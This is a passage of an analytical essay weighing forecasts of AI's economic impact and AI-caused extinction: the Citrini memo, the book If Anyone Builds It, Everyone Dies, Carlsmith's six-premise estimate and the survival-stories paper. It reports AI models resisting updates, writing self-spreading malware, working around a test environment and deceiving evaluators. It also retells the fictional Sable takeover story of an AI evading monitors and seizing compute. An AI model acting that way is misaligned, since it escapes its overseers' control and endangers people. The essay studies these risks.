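Krugman bases his reassurance partly on precedent. He can't think of a case in which a new technology caused an economic crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended. These cases are a useful reference class, but each technology replaced a narrow kind of business.

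Citrini anticipated this objection. In the memo, the fictional analysts recall that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers for the next 20 years. They argue that AI is different because it also learns the jobs that displaced workers would move to. If so, the old cases are a poor guide. But the evidence that AI destroys dozens of jobs for each one it creates comes from the memo's fictional 2028, so it can't support a claim about the real world.

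Flight's figures on job advertisements are better evidence than a historical analogy, but they describe early 2026, when the layoffs in the memo's scenario were only beginning. They count against the claim that AI was already causing mass unemployment, but are weaker evidence about 2027. The critics also differ in what they reject. Krugman is "quite sure" that Citrini is wrong about the wider economy, but says someone could persuade him that AI will disrupt many businesses. Smith takes no position on which jobs will disappear.

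In April 2026, Citrini defended writing scenarios more than it defended the forecast. It said its purpose was to explain complicated subjects to investors intuitively, sometimes through hypothetical scenarios, and joked that these had brought it death threats.

### What the disclaimer leaves

In the memo's preface, Citrini writes, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It says it wants to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. The disclaimer is partly fair. Citrini didn't say that the crash would probably happen, so nobody can refute the memo just by showing that it didn't.

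The Citrini memo calls itself a scenario, not a prediction, but it still asks investors to check how much of their portfolios rests on assumptions that "won't survive the decade". That advice makes sense only if the crash it describes is likely enough to act on. Suppose insurance against the crash costs 1% of a portfolio and would repay the whole 38% loss. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the crash is above 1/38, or about 2.6%. A cautious investor might buy it at a lower probability, but not if the chance were one in a million. So a good reason to think the chance is that small would be an argument against the memo, despite its disclaimer.

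The memo also makes a conditional claim. Its opening question is whether shares could fall because optimists are right about AI. If, for example, AI has a 10% chance of spreading as quickly as in the memo, and a crash would then have a 30% chance, the chance of a crash happening this way is 3%. Flight's point about slow adoption lowers the first number, and Krugman's point about spending lowers the second. The conditional claim will look wrong if AI replaces office workers at the memo's pace while total spending keeps growing, but it will remain untested if AI spreads slowly.

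After the fictional scenario, Citrini ends the memo with some predictions. It is "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize" but "equally certain" that AI will continue to accelerate, and it says that human intelligence will lose some of its economic value. The disclaimer doesn't apply to these statements, because they are unconditional claims about the real future.

The memo's style also works against the disclaimer. It includes invented headlines under real publishers' names, such as an October 2026 Bloomberg report that shares in the software company ServiceNow have dropped 18%. Such details can make an outcome seem more probable even to readers who know they are invented. Citrini also had a commercial interest in the argument. Eleven days earlier, it had recommended makers of physical materials over software companies, so a story in which software companies fail supported advice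 it was already selling. That is a reason to check the memo's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

### The memo's record by December 2026

Most of the chain can't be checked yet, because the memo places its recession by the second quarter of 2027, its loan defaults in the third and its crash in November. The early steps about AI have matched events well. Coding agents improved quickly, and by August 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading AI companies. The memo has the largest cloud companies spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, and in March Citrini put these companies' expected spending for 2026 at $650–700 billion, about $160–175 billion a quarter. But any optimistic forecast of AI would have included similar figures, so they are weak evidence for the memo's spiral of layoffs.

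The labour market is a better test, though the memo's numbers for 2026 are surprisingly mild. In October, job openings fall below 5.5 million, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. That implies about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5% of a workforce of roughly 170 million. To reach 10.2% by June 2028, another 8 million people would have to lose their jobs in 20 months. An ordinary slowdown caused by tariffs or high interest rates could therefore also produce the October figures. The memo's more distinctive claim is that openings collapse in software, finance and consulting but hold up in construction, healthcare and the trades, while productivity grows at its fastest rate since the 1950s.

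AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and the market in the Citrini memo peaks in October. The fall alone does not show that the memo was right, because AI shares can fall for many reasons. Investors might sell because they fear that AI will earn too little to repay the cost of the data centres, or because borrowing has become more expensive.

In the memo, AI works extremely well and chip makers keep prospering, but shares fall because laid-off professionals have stopped spending. After its peak, the market stays roughly flat until the third quarter of 2027, when the S&P 500 drops 6% in a week after a surge in unemployment claims. A fall led by AI companies therefore fits the scenario poorly. Better evidence for Citrini's scenario would be widespread layoffs of office workers followed by weak consumer spending, with shares in companies that sell to consumers falling while those of AI suppliers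 held up.

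## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a near-certain prediction of catastrophe

Unlike the Citrini memo, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an outright prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They don't say when or exactly how. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build a superintelligence, before he decided this was too dangerous. They want governments to agree an international treaty halting the development of more powerful AI, and to enforce it, if necessary, by destroying data centres.

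Scott Alexander writes in his review for Astral Codex Ten that MIRI is reluctant to give an exact probability of catastrophe, but he estimates MIRI's figure at around 95–99%. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome", which would be true even at 51%. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is sympathetic to the claim when it is limited to superintelligence built with today's techniques, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often leave out this condition. The condition matters because the claim could be true and everyone could still survive if researchers find much better techniques before anyone builds a superintelligence.

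### The argument step by step

The argument has roughly five premises.

1. Engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. A modern AI runs on hundreds of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have made the right output more likely, and adjusts it. Engineers don't need to understand the machinery that results.
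2. Training doesn't fix the goals an AI ends up with. It selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.
3. Most goals leave no room for humans. An AI that pursues one as far as it can will find better uses for the matter and energy that people live on.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. It would probably use technology that people didn't know was possible, much as the Aztecs faced guns.
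5. Its developers get only one try. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must then work on the first AI that is strong enough.

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would produce a red barn in training, but their results would differ once the AI is much more capable. Their main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many children, but it did so by giving people desires for things like sex and sweet food, and their descendants invented contraception and ice cream.

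Alexander retells a parable that illustrates the premise that most goals leave no room for humans. In it, the makers of a chatbot called Mink train it to keep users engaged. If Mink's goal becomes exactly that, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day. If training goes slightly wrong and Mink prefers artificial chat partners, it has no use for people and kills them.

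The argument also requires an AI that pursues goals persistently, and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that an AI would. They do argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it persistent, because persistence helps it succeed. They say that an AI "wants" something in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* mentions one of their examples, in which OpenAI's model o1 was taking a hacking test and the computer it had to break into failed to start. o1 found a way to start the computer so that it output the answer directly.

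The premise about room for humans looks like the weakest of the five. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that an AI's goals may go somewhat wrong in new situations, but argues that this doesn't show they will go wrong badly enough for the AI to disempower humanity. Some unintended goals might also be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whoever grades its work. Developers could give it that score.

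In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt. He grants that if a superintelligence reshaped the world to suit slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be almost worthless to people. But he thinks developers should avoid giving AI such goals and aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Those refusals only have to hold in the situations the AI actually meets, so its motives could be quite strange, just as an image classifier can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this. An AI with even a few long-term goals might find a harmful act that its refusals don't cover.

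### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction an "easy call" if it doesn't depend on details that nobody can foresee. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their analogies. Any particular lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. A chess player can also foresee losing to Stockfish without foreseeing its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares regard human extinction by a superintelligence as an easy call too.

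Inferences like these are sound when nearly all the probability lies on paths with the same ending. If E is the ending, and exactly one of the paths will happen, then

P(E) = P(path 1) × P(E | path 1) + P(path 2) × P(E | path 2) + …

When every P(E | path) is close to 1, the total is close to 1, whichever path is the most likely.

In each of the analogies, people have good evidence that the paths lead to the same outcome. Lottery organisers make every combination equally likely, so anyone can calculate the odds. Physicists have a well-tested theory of heat, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Without such evidence, uncertainty about the path is no reason to expect a particular outcome.

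Nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive, so the book has to show from its premises that nearly all the paths to one lead to extinction. A near-certain prediction also leaves little room for exceptions. Suppose people have a 50% chance of survival on some paths and no chance on the rest. Extinction is then 97% likely only if the paths with a chance of survival have a combined probability of 6%.

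The chess analogy supports the premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. But chess players start with equal pieces, and humans would start with nearly all the factories and armies. The analogy doesn't support the premises about goals, because Stockfish's makers chose its goal. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to.

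In an earlier essay, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that he tries to ask which outcomes are possible rather than which one will happen, and that outcomes that seem inevitable should be relatively rare. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also concedes that predictions that seem easy can be wrong, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

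### What the Sable story is for

The middle of the book tells the story of an invented AI called Sable. Its makers run it for 16 hours on all their chips to solve hard mathematical problems. A new technique makes it more capable the more chips it has. Sable starts to reason in a form its monitors don't recognise, then plants its new aims in the weaker version that the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal money and computing power, and sabotage rival AI companies. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve different cancers. People desperate for cures hand Sable ever more computing power, until it becomes superintelligent and no longer needs them.

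Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as one example of how disaster could happen, and say that nobody can know the details. Mowshowitz points out that Sable often tries several tactics at once, and that it doesn't matter which one works. Yudkowsky and Soares also make things hard for Sable, to show that the ending doesn't depend on its luck.

Quirk thinks the story undermines the book's own method because it gives readers a hard call to attack, and those who reject a detail may think they have refuted the whole argument. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the story as science fiction. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, finds it needlessly dramatic, but he mainly objects to the new technique, which lets one AI jump from safe to dangerous in hours. He and other moderates expect many competing AIs to improve over years. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should argue that such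 a jump is likely if they believe it is. Mowshowitz replies that similar techniques have already begun to appear, as in Google DeepMind's Deep Think.

The video channel AI in Context changed the plot of the Sable scenario for a 40-minute retelling. One reason, according to its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was that Sable has abilities the most powerful models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words.

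Objections to the virus or the stolen money don't weaken the main argument, because an AI could replace either. Other parts of the plot are harder to replace. Mowshowitz identifies three "hard steps": the copies of Sable work together towards one goal, Sable gets well ahead of other AIs, and nobody notices in time to organise a response. Many other routes to extinction would need similar steps, so evidence against these steps would also count against the book's conclusion.

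### Counting goals

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have bad goals partly because of a counting argument. In the general form given by *Counting arguments in AI safety*, if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. An AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny share of them are compatible with human survival.

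This reasoning may rest on the principle of indifference, under which every possibility gets the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. With N possible goals, of which k are safe, the chance of a safe one is k/N. But the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and the principle includes no rule for choosing a division. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, the chance of a side shorter than half a metre is 50%. Those same cubes have a volume below an eighth of a cubic metre, and if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 12.5%. In the same way, dividing an AI's goals into "safe" and "unsafe" gives a 50% chance of safety, while counting each arrangement of the universe that an AI might aim for as a separate goal gives a chance of almost zero.

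Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks fail on examples they haven't seen. For example, a network might have to learn a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 inputs by training on 924 of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ rules that fit the training data, one for each way of answering the other 100. Fewer than one in a quadrillion of these rules gets 90 or more of the new answers right. By this reasoning, the network should do no better than a coin toss on new inputs. Real networks usually do far better, because training doesn't choose at random among the rules that fit.

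Belrose and Pope were attacking a narrower claim than the book's. Their target was an argument, set out in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), that AI will "scheme", or pretend to share its developers' goals in order to gain power later. In the strict version, training probably produces a schemer because most of the possible AIs that do well in training are schemers. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. It doesn't require all goals to be equally likely, but it can't justify a probability of 95% either.

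Another reply is that early networks often did fail on new examples, until engineers found ways to prevent it. Engineers may not have found equivalent methods for goals. An AI can also keep its skills in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. Researchers once trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the right. Both sides can cite this result. The original training hadn't settled which goal the AI would learn, but moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely fixed the problem once the researchers knew what to vary.

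In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument than the counting argument. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct because evolution could produce that instinct far more easily than a squirrel that understands winter and plans for it. Training likewise tends to find whatever most easily improves an AI's behaviour, such as an urge to flatter users instead of a wish to help them. This is a specific reason to expect the wrong goals, so the argument doesn't rely on the principle of indifference.

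*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that training resembles evolution. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have made early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. AI systems learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human writing before developers train them to behave that way. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand these ideas without caring about them, but they may be easier to turn into goals if the AI already understands them. Dog breeding is arguably a closer comparison than natural selection, since breeders watch how their animals behave and choose the friendly ones.

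### Which side assumes less?

Each side says its own expectation needs fewer assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't assume a malicious AI, a foolish instruction or any particular goal, because they think almost any goal would lead to extinction. They think a good outcome is what needs a special explanation. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* treats extinction as the extraordinary claim, and the argument for it as a string of thought experiments and unexamined premises. A critic of this kind thinks the simplest explanation for an AI's helpful behavior is that training made it helpful.

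Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few of the possible outcomes would be good, but this matters only if training has no strong tendency towards those outcomes. Their critics focus on the number of steps in the argument. By the conjunction rule, its five premises together can't be more probable than the least probable of them, although multiplying estimates for each has problems of its own. The critics' simpler account also assumes that helpful behaviour will continue in an AI far more capable than any yet tested.

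### What today's models can show

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite recent models' misbehaviour as a sign of "alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models showed or acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. ChatGPT fed some users' delusions, although it would readily say that doing so is harmful. This is good evidence that an AI can know what its makers want and not do it.

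The behaviour of current models is weaker evidence that their drives are alien. Carlsmith observes that when models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do so for goals that people recognise, such as finishing a task. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), makes the same point about flattery, which keeps users engaged and so makes money. However, a recognisable goal can still be dangerous. Mink, the book's hypothetical chatbot, is meant to keep its users chatting, and its pursuit of that goal leads to people being kept in cages.

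A 2026 finding led one critic to reconsider. Changing Lanes reports that Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would lead to punishment. They were apparently trying to affect what happened to someone else, which suggests that AI can pursue goals beyond its assigned task. But wanting to spare someone punishment is a very human goal, so the result is stronger evidence that AI wants things than that it wants strange things.

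Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count its failures as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its successes as evidence that alignment is easy. Collier similarly calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the book offers metaphors where it needs a testable theory. They have an interest in the dispute, because their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

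A failed test can reasonably count for more than a passed one, because a dangerous AI has a reason to behave well while people are testing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one 95%. If the model fails, her probability of danger should rise to 83%, but if it passes, it should fall only to 49%. Each pass is still some evidence of safety, and a hundred independent passes would bring her probability below 2%. Real tests should reassure her much less, because they aren't independent. A model that can fool one may be able to fool the others.

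Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, because AI might redesign itself or a breakthrough might produce a different kind of AI. That is a fair reason to discount good behaviour in today's models, but it applies equally to the failures the book lists.

### Serious risk without near-certainty

Several reviewers accept that AI could kill everyone but think the book overstates how likely this is. Mowshowitz would add "probably" to the title. Alexander estimates the chance at below 25%. Jakub Kraus, writing for Lawfare, thinks the thesis depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

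Collier argues that the book's case depends on AI going from subhuman to superhuman very quickly, since otherwise developers could learn from weaker systems and would have more than one try. Yet the book has only two sentences on this idea, in the introduction, and never defends it. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. He is right that even slow progress must at some point produce the first AI that could defeat humanity. But the slower the progress, the more that AI will resemble ones people have already studied, so near-certainty is harder to defend without a fast jump. It is fair to criticize the omission, because Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument.

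Collier also notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. The book argues that AI is dangerous partly because engineers grow it rather than write it. A conclusion that stays the same after a complete change in technology may be robust, but then its supporters can't treat the new technology as a major reason to believe it.

The philosopher Will MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and his own estimate of the existential risk from AI is about 1–10%. He expects that once AI automates AI research, three to five years of progress will fit into one, and he gives much larger intelligence explosions a 10–20% chance. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to his criticism of the book and said that MIRI regards current safety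 research as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time. A commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 30% isn't confident of either claim, so she doesn't have to defend either.

In the same discussion, Bensinger told Shlegeris that the exact size of the risk mattered far less to MIRI than agreement that the situation is dangerous and that governments should get involved. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised near-certain extinction, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that claim.

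Quirk thinks the exact probability doesn't affect the main decision, because nobody should build a superintelligence whether the risk is 10%, 50% or 90%. But the probability does affect what people should do if a worldwide ban is unlikely. If safety research is almost bound to fail, campaigning for a ban is the only thing worth doing, even if it probably won't succeed. If the risk is closer to 20%, many smaller measures could each reduce it, and MacAskill wants people to pursue most of them at once. He worries that the book will lead some readers to give up on those measures. He recalls someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety but was annoyed by the idea, because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they believed would never happen.

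## Multiplying probabilities: six premises for catastrophe and four survival stories

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction is nearly certain, but they don't estimate the probability of each step in their argument. Other writers split the question into parts, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Carlsmith lists what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne list the ways humanity could survive.

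### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that people permanently lose control to AI by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The AI in question outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and understands how gaining power would help them succeed.

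| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power against people's wishes than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power in this way and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
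| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless an AI actively deceived its developers. He thought such deception was possible, but that it was a fairly specific behaviour developers would be watching for. He was also cautious about the fifth premise, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, might still stop the AI before losing control completely.

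In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that the number was unstable, ranging from about 1% with low estimates for every premise to about 40% with high ones. He also noted that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which could bias him in ways that are hard to correct.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers only catastrophes caused by AI that seeks power for itself. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* points out that lists of premises like his can miss other dangers, such as a terrorist who uses AI to plan a catastrophic attack. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even if nobody had a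 strong incentive to build one.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", a way of making almost anything look improbable. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

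Yudkowsky thinks forecasts like this go wrong because people don't adjust their later estimates enough. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, but people change their minds less when they imagine this success than when they see it. Forecasters also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, a long enough list of stages will drive the product towards zero.

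Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, makes the same objection to the six premises. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain gives each step about 50%, which produces 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects it reflects the method more than the evidence.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by adding a version with only three premises: people can build the AI, safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI that looks attractive, and the dangerous AI causes an existential catastrophe. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version.

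Soares's own estimates better show how much the number of steps matters. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For all six he got about 69%, so doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by only a tenth. On the same three premises, his answer is 17 times Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from how hard they think safety is and what they expect to happen if developers fail, and hardly any comes from when they think people will be able to build the AI.

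For example, Soares doubted that the world would get a useful warning, because he thought an AI capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage would probably also be capable of killing everyone. He added that Covid was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet he expected governments to keep allowing risky virus research. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, countries would ban AI research and might threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. They would still disagree about this if they made a single estimate instead of six.

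Carlsmith's general reply is that some outcomes do require several separate things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well means dividing the argument where the real uncertainties are. He thinks a catastrophe by 2070 requires at least that people build the AI in time, that alignment is a real problem and that people fail to solve it.

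Jeff Kaufman also defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every estimate conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He added that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the final figure. But a business can measure each share, which Carlsmith couldn't do for his premises. Kaufman accepts that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully account for them.

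That difficulty could explain part of Carlsmith's low figure. If he had raised the third, fourth and fifth premises to 60%, 80% and 60%, the product would have been 14% instead of 5%. None of these changes is large, and Carlsmith told Soares he was already thinking of raising the fifth.

An author can also make survival look unlikely by listing things it requires. Soares gives an example where humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that humanity might not need all three, since researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. The forum user TFD describes a related error in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If an author lists ten separate routes to a disaster and gives each 5% when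 the right figure is 2%, the probabilities add up to 50% instead of 20%.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with a two-premise argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways each premise could fail.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main challenge |
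|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI keeps improving, and may start to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful | Countries and companies are in a race, and each gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity | AI and people will compete for resources and control |
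| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal | Every safety method can fail, and people need protection for a very long time |

*AI Survival Stories* uses "survival" loosely. Humanity doesn't count as surviving if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. An outcome where AI runs the government but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives still counts as survival. Carlsmith would probably call that outcome a catastrophe if AI had taken power against people's wishes.

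Cappelen and colleagues also consider a much longer period than Carlsmith does, a few thousand years. This makes every survival story harder to believe. A ban, for example, would have to last longer than any government has. They think an accident is one plausible way to get a ban, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But they note that cars kill over a million people a year and haven't been banned, and that no restraint prompted by an accident has yet lasted a thousand years.

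Alignment, as they define it, doesn't require AI to be kind. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics, or that leaves to explore space, might ignore people entirely. They doubt this would last, because companies want AI that does useful work. If one AI left Earth, companies would build another that stayed.

The long period counts most against survival through oversight, because small risks add up. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of getting through 3,000 years is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 58,000. But the risk might fall as safety methods improve. If it were 1% over the whole first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would stay below 2% however long humanity lasted. Cappelen and colleagues instead expect new dangers to keep appearing, because developers who have made one AI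 safe will go on to build a more powerful one. Their pessimism about oversight therefore depends on AI development continuing for centuries without reaching a limit or a lasting ban.

### From four stories to one number

To get the probability of destruction, which they call P(doom), Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail).

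The survival-stories paper gives five sets of figures to illustrate its method. The percentage under each of the four stories is the chance that it succeeds, given that the earlier stories have failed.

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
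| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |

The strong optimist puts the chance of destruction at 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, and the pessimist puts it at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Their ninefold disagreement on each of the four factors compounds, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ only by a factor of about three.

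Their case against a technical plateau relies on evidence up to 2024, and AI progress since then has strengthened it. They mention that some people expected a plateau because larger language models might never learn to plan, or because developers might run out of human writing to train them on. Neither problem stopped progress. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. AI could still hit a limit before it can destroy humanity, perhaps because it is much worse at acting in the physical world than at mathematics and programming. But that limit would now have to lie above these abilities and hold for thousands of years, so a 50% chance for this story is hard to justify.

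Ruling out a technical plateau would only double the moderate optimist's P(doom), from 6.25% to 12.5%, if the other estimates stayed the same. Lowering the chance of a plateau from 50% to 10% would raise P(doom) to 11.25%. Similarly, raising the probabilities of Carlsmith's first two premises to 95% each would increase his original result from 5% to 9%. However, fast progress also leaves less time to agree on a ban or solve alignment, so the other estimates may have to change too.

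### Moving the burden of proof

When people hear a story about how AI destroys humanity, they tend to dismiss it as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues list survival stories instead because this "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who must explain how humanity will survive. This is a fair demand of anyone who is confident of survival.

Listing survival stories instead of premises doesn't change the logic. Each of Carlsmith's premises becomes a survival story if it is false. For example, one version of the alignment story is that safe AI turns out not to be much harder to build than dangerous AI. Carlsmith made this conversion in an appendix and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the same answer as before.

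Cappelen and colleagues also argue that optimists need strong opinions to keep the risk below 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail. This is less demanding than it sounds, because two stories with a 50% chance each already give 75%, and two with 55% each give about 80%. A person can therefore reach 5% by giving each of the four stories slightly better than even odds. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible needs much stronger opinions, since getting it below 1 in 1,000 would require about an 82% chance for every story.

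How much defense each survival story needs also depends on how broadly it is defined. The "alignment" story here covers any outcome in which powerful AI has no reason to destroy humanity, not only success at the difficult research goal the name suggests. A reader who thinks only of that goal may give the story too low a probability.

### When the stories fail together

Cappelen and colleagues apply the Swiss cheese model, an established model of how accidents happen, to the four survival stories. Each story is a layer of protection with holes in it, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. The four layers protect people much less if the same cause makes holes in all of them.

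Imagine that the world is equally likely to be "easy" or "hard". In an easy world each layer works 90% of the time, and in a hard world only 10%. Someone who doesn't know which world she is in will give each layer, considered alone, a 50% chance of working. Multiplying four failures at 50% gives 6.25%. But the true chance that all four fail is

½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%.

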